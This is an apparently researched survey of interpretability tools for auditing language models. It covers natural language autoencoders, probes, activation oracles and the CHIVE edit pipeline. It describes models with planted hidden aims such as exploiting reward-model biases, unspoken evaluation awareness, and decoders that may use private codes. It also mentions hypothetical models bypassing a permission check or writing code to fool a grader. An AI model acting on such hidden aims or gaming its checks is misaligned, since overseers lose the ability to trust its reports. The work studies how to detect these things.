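Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for particular biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea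 that connected them.

The two methods read the same layer but returned different information about it. The SAE had learned its features from general text, which presumably seldom mentions the idea of a reward model's bias. The NLA writes descriptions in ordinary words, so it doesn't need a feature prepared in advance. But its advantage was limited to finding the idea that connects the model's habits, and agents that used it did not find significantly more of the individual habits.

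When agents could search all the training data, an NLA still raised their success rate. When they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents, a search for "reward model" usually found the answer almost at once, and the NLA did not help. Agents did better with this smaller collection than with all the data, because with all the data they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched the later data.

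The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the link to reward models. The earlier work had not found the feature in later layers either. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

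It is uncertain how much of the winning explanation came from the activation. Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the target, so the verbalizer had also learned from the documents about the Oxford paper. It might have taken only chocolate in a recipe from the activation and added the rest from what it had learned, much as a decoder in an earlier experiment supplied Mohammad Aziz's country from his name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the starting weights contain this knowledge, and they interpret the result as the NLA's training having elicited it. The failure at the later layer is evidence against this knowledge being the only source, since the verbalizer should then have succeeded at any layer. An NLA that started from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and read the same activations would be a cleaner test.

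The criterion for winning is also open to some doubt. The researchers found that the grader from previous work gave too little weight to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to the rubric and adjusted the grader until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports. The clause seems reasonable, but it helps any tool that produces explicit statements about the model's internals, and NLAs do this more than any other tool in the test.

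### A marker for unspoken evaluation awareness

The secrets described so far are the same in every conversation, but Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for a state that varies from prompt to prompt. Their version of Qwen3.5-27B, which writes § when it recognises a test, learned to do this from invented documents about a fictional family of models. Further training then removed most remarks about tests from its written reasoning.

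The researchers read activations from before the model wrote the symbol and tested whether each method could predict which responses would contain it. They built every method on the original Qwen3.5-27B, so none had learned what the symbol meant. They tried ten linear probes and 22 scores from the Jacobian lens, based on the probability it gave to words about testing or deployment. They also asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment.

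All three kinds of method did best just before the model began its reasoning. These are the AUROC scores at that token for the best version of each:

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
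| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the results. The scores on BIG-Bench Hard are particularly doubtful because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The oracle's training also added little. An ordinary copy of the model that received the same activations reached a median of 0.58 when the researchers chose its best version in the same way.

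Which methods worked depended on the prompts. The probe and the lens worked fairly well on real conversations, where the oracle was close to chance. On EvalAwareBench, the oracle scored highest and the probe was at chance. If all three were imperfect readings of a single signal, we would expect them to do well and badly on roughly the same prompts.

The direction from one of the other probes was the most effective for changing how often the model wrote the symbol. Pushing the activations along it towards "evaluation" raised the rate on HarmBench's harmful requests from 5% to 41%. The symbol can evidently depend on this direction, but natural differences along it did not predict when the symbol would appear (median AUROC 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). This may be because the push was much larger than those differences.

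All of this assumes that the symbol marks awareness of a test. The best evidence that it does comes from telling the model whether it is being evaluated. When told that it was, the model wrote the symbol on 94% of HarmBench requests instead of 5%. When told that it was not, its rate on MMLU's exam questions fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%. A model that had only learned to add § to multiple-choice questions would not respond this way.

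The symbol also appears to miss much of the model's awareness of being tested. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test (a correlation of 0.42), but was slightly less likely to appear where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). In simulated workplace scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the original model voiced such a suspicion in 13.5% of responses. The trained model wrote the symbol in 0.2% of responses, and in 0.4% even after being told that it was in an evaluation. The researchers attribute these low rates to the scenarios' format, which differs greatly from that of the training prompts.

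A method that correctly detected suspicion of a harmful request would therefore often count as wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that the methods can't predict this symbol than that they can't detect evaluation awareness. A probe fitted to the trained model's own activations, with the symbol as its label, would help distinguish these possibilities. If it also failed, the information was probably not present in a simple form at the tokens the methods read.

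### How the training affects what the methods find

Fine-tuning on one narrow topic can leave traces in a model's activations that are much easier to find than those left by ordinary training. Minder and colleagues showed this in 2025 by averaging the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, often on unrelated text. Adding an amplified version of that average to the fine-tuned model's activations often made it write about what it had been trained on. The traces were often strongest on the first few tokens, which may be related to Blasi Núñez and colleagues' success at reading secrets from the tokens before the user's message.

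Mixing unrelated examples into the training data made the marks fainter. Cywiński and colleagues didn't do this in an early version of their study, and found that this made activation-based methods unrealistically effective on the taboo models. They therefore retrained the models on data that was mostly general chat. Karvonen and colleagues also mixed in ordinary chats when they trained models on harmful advice. Their oracle and the activation difference lens then averaged only 2 out of 5 on the scale from the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, although that comparison used different models.

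Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the models displayed the quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

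The results varied widely, even among models that behaved alike. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect, and the order changed with the quirk, the detection method and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

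The most realistic method often produced the least readable models. In it, the researchers worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding it at the end. They found a cheaper way to get a similar effect by training a new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods | 41% |
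| Built into the original training | 11% |
| Learned from another model's outputs | 16% |
| Learned from the outputs of a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a signature in the model, and that a model trained only on another model's normal answers doesn't pick it up. Their models are tiny by current standards and the quirks are mild, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The wide variation is still a problem for any claim based on a single model organism.

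Some of this variation had already appeared in AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It includes models trained to show the same behaviour with different training objectives and extra training against disclosure. According to Szablewski and colleagues, these models differed in how easy they were to interpret, but nobody had matched them for how strongly they showed the behaviour. A tool could therefore do better on one model either because the training left clearer traces or because the model showed the behaviour more often.

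### From planted secrets to natural states

Finding a planted secret is good evidence that a method can get information that isn't in the text from a model's activations. It is much weaker evidence about how often the method would find something that arose naturally. On behaviours that nobody planted, decoders have so far done no better than a reader of the transcript.

One reason is that the investigator usually knows what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues asked their oracle "What is the secret word in this text?", and each of Cywiński's auditors knew what kind of secret its target held. The agent that audited Haiku 3.5 knew that the model was misaligned, but its question was much more open. Even with an NLA, it failed in more than 80% of its attempts. In a real audit, an investigator may not know whether there is anything to find.

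A planted secret also gives a method many chances to detect it. A taboo model has the same secret word in every conversation, so an investigator can collect readings from hundreds of prompts and look for what recurs, but a passing suspicion may be present for only a few tokens of one response. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing the model with the original. A natural state may have been in the original too, in which case the comparison would subtract it out.

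Most of these scores measure only how often a method finds a secret that exists. An auditor also needs to know how often it would report one in a model that has none. The checks with an ordinary Gemma and with other models' secret words partly measure this, and the NLA that mentioned "book" for every model shows why they are necessary. If a method flagged 5% of clean models, and 1% of all models had a hidden aim, most of the models it flagged would be clean, even if it caught every model with a hidden aim.

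Failures need a similar check, because a method can't find a secret that is absent from the activations it reads. The taboo models could refuse without using their word, and the Haiku 3.5 variant's central idea was readable only at some layers. Before treating a failure as a limit of the method, researchers can alter the same activations and see whether the behaviour changes, or fit a probe to them with the correct labels, which they don't have for a natural state.

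## Whether explanations predict what the model would do

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help a reader predict that behaviour. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease, and its explanation is that the patient's age was decisive. If this is true, changing the age in the prompt should often change the diagnosis. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. An explanation is good if a reader who has it can predict the model's response to an edited input better than a reader who doesn't.

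Researchers can check such a prediction by running the model on the edited input, so the test also works for behaviour that nobody planted.

### Finding behaviour to explain

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour and tests which edits to the prompt change it. In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

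`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. It occurred 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and 73% of the time with the original names and a comment explaining what each parameter did. Gemma apparently gave more weight to names that suggest limits than to the arithmetic, which it had worked through correctly.

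CHIVE has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from real users' conversations with chatbots, and most of the rest involve tools.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
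3. **Investigate.** An agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each one, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The agent's explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured changes. They turn each investigation into up to four claims of the form "this edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop anything in between. The gap helps because, with 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily shift a rate by 10 points.

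The false claims are plausible because they describe edits the agent thought worth testing. The researchers removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Predictions with and without activations

A predictor agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations:

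- An activation oracle answered one question per call about a stretch of the transcript.
- An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
- An SAE listed the 15 strongest features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.

The predictor couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. These are the AUROC scores for claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

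| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. Opus did use the tools' output, changing its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. But it mostly changed its answer to say that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy was about 72%, compared with 73% from the transcript alone.

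Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to make the tools useful, but none helped. They allowed from two to ten calls per claim and from 16 to 64 tokens per call, and every change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B was the target, with or without written reasoning, or when the researchers put back the Gemma claims they had filtered out.

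The transcript-only score leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

### A missing link between cause and behaviour

The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search the NLA's descriptions for such a statement, and it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. The researchers checked the flagged descriptions by hand, which would catch false alarms but not statements the search had missed.

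Weaker clues were more common. The descriptions contained some support for the claim in 47% of cases where it was true and 30% of cases where it was false. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so they added little to what a reader could already see in the transcript.

A reasonable description can still mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user hadn't named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default ended the behaviour. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default didn't matter.

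In another case, an omission from the NLA's descriptions helped the predictor. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would stop doing this if the prompt included a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly predicted that the reminder probably wouldn't work.

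The result contrasts with the successes on planted secrets, where a method can look for content that isn't in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt and the effect is in the response, so neither stands out. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain the relationship between cause and effect, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or trace its computation. The relationship might also be present but missing from the tools' output, or the predictors might need to use the tools better.

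An activation may not contain the information needed to predict what the model would do with a different input. It is the result of a computation on one input, and what the model would compute from another depends on its weights. The activation could still contain clues, such as traces of an answer the model almost gave. Researchers can look for such clues in experiments with hints.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

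Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They counted Qwen as influenced by the square if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. There were 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

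Claude Opus 4.8 then read an NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an earlier test that looks similar, but it covered only whether the squares mark correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Whether the square changed Qwen's answer depends on what Qwen would have done without it.

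Bazzani and Mossing also built a better NLA that read many layers and earlier tokens, and they briefly rewarded it for making accurate claims. It improved on most of their tests but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps didn't help either. They cite the CHIVE result and suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would otherwise have done, and that NLAs may already report whatever information is there.

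Probes give some evidence against this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, probes applied just before the answer could detect whether a hint had changed it, while the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Both findings could be right, because Bazzani and Mossing read an earlier token and the information might not exist until the model has compared the options.

A small audit points the same way as those probes. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, the outcome, tested two of the smaller released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked the models survey questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. A response counted as swayed if the answer changed to the suggested option. A simple classifier then tried to recover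 three facts from the words of the NLA's description:

| Fact to recover | AUROC on survey questions |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model gave | at least 0.98 |
| Which answer the pressure favoured | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

When the pressure came from a claimed majority, a linear probe on the same activations recovered the last fact with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the description. When the pressure came from a person's stated preference, the gap was much smaller (0.68 compared with 0.60). In both cases, the model's answer alone predicted that fact about as well as the description did.

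The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples. It might also have learned to recognise questions on which the model has no firm view. That would help predict who can sway the model, but it would not show that the model had been swayed. Each run used only 200 survey questions, and the results were less clear on another dataset, where descriptions scored 0.83 to 0.92 but there were only 32 distinct statements.

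Sood also tried to find out why the descriptions omit whether the pressure had worked. Adding a true sentence about this helped the NLA's reconstructor no more than adding a false one. If the information doesn't improve the reconstruction, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. However, the reconstructor may have been unable to use a sentence so unlike its training text.

Sood relied on a classifier because a language model judged the descriptions poorly. In a test where a planted word appeared in every description of a swayed response and in none of the other descriptions, the judge picked the right description from a pair only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. This may partly reflect how Sood set up the task, but a judge's failure to find information in a description is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

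### Reasoning that the model does not write down

An NLA might be more useful for prediction if it revealed the steps a model takes before answering. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test of this by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who had three open models answer about 900 competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. They then examined the descriptions released NLAs generated of the activation just before the answer.

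In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of a line through two points. The description of Gemma-3-27B's activation included the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most descriptions were less informative. These are the results for Gemma on the 123 easiest problems:

| What the NLA's description contained | When Gemma was right (45 problems) | When Gemma was wrong (78 problems) |
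|---|---|---|
| Gemma's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% |

Only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers contained anything like a coherent chain of reasoning. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across all the problems, and only two of the descriptions for those answers identified a mistake that plausibly explained the answer.

One of the two problems asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, which would explain the error because the smallest one is 561. But Claude Opus guessed the same explanation from the problem and the wrong answer alone, so the description may not have revealed anything new.

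An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote more fluent solutions. But given the activations for the text of the problem, it seemed to produce a convincing solution just as often when Qwen had got the answer badly wrong. The oracle was probably recovering the problem and solving it itself.

Not all of these low scores are evidence against the decoders. The models may have guessed many of the answers, in which case there was no reasoning to find. The NLAs also read a layer about two-thirds of the way through, where the model may not yet have computed its answer.

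Training decoders for longer may not fix the problem. In a similar test on 4,913 problems, Bazzani and Mossing measured how often an NLA mentioned a plausible technique for reaching Qwen3-8B's answer. This rate rose over the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though the NLA kept getting better at reconstructing activations. They suggest that the NLA replaces details of the reasoning with information that helps more with reconstruction.

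### Training models to predict their own responses

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data for self-reports. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own past responses and trained them to answer "Yes" or "No" to claims about edits. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself. The larger model's improvement therefore can't be due to learning from a stronger investigator.

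The training carried over to questions about hints, which had not been part of it. The models had answered after a user stated an opinion about a moral dispute, or after a cue such as a professor's opinion pointed to one option in an exam question. They then had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B and Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, said that it would:

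| Predictor | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" almost every time. After training, it did slightly better than Opus on opinions and much worse on exam cues. The 397B model usually answered "No", even after training. Its AUROC improved, however, so it had learned to rank the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

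On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 for ordinary conversations and for simulated conversations designed to test a model's safety, which the training data did not include. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, mainly on behaviour with vague causes.

To test for privileged access, the team trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The trained self-reports therefore seem to draw on knowledge of how the target model tends to behave, which another model can learn equally well from the same examples.

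This is puzzling because Belinda Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was 25 points better than Llama-3.1-8B at predicting the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile. A model may also have to learn its general habits before it can benefit from any inside information, and this may take more data when the behaviour is so varied. The responses are also probably too long for a model to rerun internally before it answers.

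### When self-explanations help

A yes-or-no prediction is only useful if someone has already thought of the edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the two models to explain their behaviour in their own words, using the reports from the investigations. The larger model's accuracy at citing a hint only when it had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve.

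Five other models then received the explanations and had to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident but often wrong about the effects.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached a more encouraging result with simpler tasks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, make yes-or-no judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Each model also explained its judgement. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar profile, with and without the explanation. The similar profiles differed from the originals in one or two features and were mostly real entries from the same datasets.

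The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82.5% with it, they gain 7.5 of a possible 25 points, so NSG is 30%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. It varied more by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

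An explanation might help only because it describes a sensible way to reach the answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
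| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other families did, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the other families' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit. Predictors mostly gained from learning how a competent model might make the judgement, which a model from another family could also have explained.

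Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to another question about the same Wikipedia passage. Across three small open models, seeing the reasoning a model wrote before answering improved a predictor's accuracy on the model's exact answer by 18 to 24 percentage points. Seeing an explanation written after the answer improved it by only 3 to 4 points. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18, so about three-quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama.

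Even a model's written reasoning can give the wrong cause for its choice. In one of CHIVE's cases, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and described it in its reasoning as a big hit. When the pipeline moved the programme to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was based on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

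Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their own results may have been less positive because the tasks differed. A patient's profile has only a few features, and a model's explanation can identify the ones that mattered. CHIVE uses long, varied responses and deliberately selects behaviour that a strong model failed to predict, so it is unsurprising that the models explain these cases poorly. Mayne and colleagues' predictors were also weaker than Opus 4.8, so an explanation could help them more.

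### Questions that rerunning the model cannot settle

Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need an explanation to predict the result. CHIVE's test is therefore a stand-in for cases where nobody can make a clean edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected what a model did. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such cases differ from theirs in several ways. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, while an audit may concern a model that writes code to fool its grader. More sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Auditors can also focus on the few tool outputs that are unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE measures the average case.

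Audits often make claims about what a model believed, which the CHIVE test doesn't score. A tool that correctly detected concealment would be valuable even if it couldn't predict the effect of any edit. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that claims about belief often imply a prediction. Suppose a tool indicates that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate.

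They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. For the bypass, an investigator could state in the prompt that the check is deliberate and that nobody may go around it. If the model still bypassed the check, its belief that doing so was legitimate probably wasn't the reason. If it stopped, the cause would be less clear, because the new sentence is also an instruction.

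## Checking an explanation against the activation it describes

An auditor who reads in a decoder's explanation that a model suspected it was being tested usually has no label showing whether it did, and often no clean way to remove the suspicion and rerun the model. The auditor can still run several checks using only the activation, the text the model had read, and further runs of the decoder.

### Reconstruction and copied text

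An NLA's built-in check is whether the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that success shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

Quoting the input is an easy way to identify an activation, since the activation was computed from it. Bazzani and Mossing measured how well this could work by training a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, within the usual range for finished NLAs.

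Their standard NLA did little copying. The longest run of tokens its descriptions shared with the source averaged 2.8 tokens. When they gave an NLA the activations from 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one, that average rose to 11.2. This version had an FVE of about 0.8 and did better than the standard one on only one of their tests. They don't consider copying a major problem so far, and counting shared tokens is an easy way to watch for it.

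### Tests for a private code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also share a private code. The reconstruction score can't be used to detect one, because any consistent recoding of the text leaves the score unchanged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Rewriting should destroy any information the verbalizer had encoded in its exact wording or in the order of its points. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training.

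Two other rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims and one that compressed the description to two or three sentences, substantially lowered reconstruction quality. Some loss was expected because both remove content, but the drop after removing contradictions suggests that claims may help the reconstructor even when they can't all be true.

Paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning, so they can detect only a code that depends on form. Suppose a pair uses "silk" whenever a merchant is selling salt. A good French translation will still mention silk, and a reconstructor that understands French will still decode it as salt.

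Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small artificial settings. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so the true content was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false words. Dingeto detected the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The share of claims in the affected slots that mattered to the reconstruction was 53% to 89% with the original reconstructor and 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims still mattered after the swap, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

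The same swap gave milder results on two released NLAs, and only Gemma's showed signs of private conventions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also found that a reconstructor could rebuild activations almost as well from plain English that its partner hadn't written as from its partner's descriptions. A swap could still miss a convention that both NLAs had learned from similar warm-start data.

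### False claims about the text

Many statements in a description are about the passage the model was reading, so anyone with the passage can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge each one. Claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than claims about named people or alleged quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage.

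With more training, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false claims stayed substantial and roughly constant. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites another evaluation in which nearly every NLA description examined contained something that the surrounding context contradicted.

Claims that recur in the NLA's descriptions of nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente's team found this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counting how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. In practice, the team reads descriptions for themes and gives more weight to details that recur.

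This rule can fail in two ways. A systematic mistake would also recur, because the same verbalizer describes every token and neighbouring activations are similar. A correct description of a thought that lasts only a token or two would not recur.

These results also don't provide an error rate for claims about the model's thinking, and nobody has measured one. A claim like "The model suspects a test" might belong to the more reliable group, because it resembles a theme more than a quotation, but it also goes further beyond the text than a statement of topic does.

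### Deleting and changing single claims

Researchers can also use reconstruction to check an explanation one claim at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor provides only weak evidence about whether any particular claim is true.

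Deletion removes everything a sentence conveys. If a description names the wrong Korean chronicle, deleting the sentence also removes a clue that the passage is about Korean history, so the reconstruction may suffer even though the claim was false. Replacing only the chronicle's name tests the name itself. Dingeto made changes of this kind to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

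effect of a claim = r(original description) − r(description with that claim changed)

r measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, scaled so that 0 is the average match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match. The original descriptions scored well, at 0.84, but changing a claim lowered r by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases and by more than 0.02 in only 4.2%. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. The descriptions evidently scored well because they conveyed the gist of the text.

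The 2% figure is a lower bound because the reconstruction score often misses information that is in the activation. A related control used topics known to be in the activation, and the score picked out the topic only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also have been absent from the activation. A probe recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the gist.

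A claim that doesn't affect reconstruction may be made up, or it may be true but correspond to only a small part of the activation. An unspoken suspicion could easily be that small a part.

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that pass this check. The reward rose, but an independent audit found that the verbalizer was no more faithful. It had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim for the reward.

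### Editing a description and steering with the difference

All the checks so far leave the target model alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used edited descriptions to change its behaviour. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, AR, and added the difference to the activation:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, where steering worked about half the time, a push at least half the activation's length eliminated endings in "rabbit". Some of the new endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

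Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same method consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. An edit may therefore fail because the NLA was trained at the wrong layer, even if its description is correct.

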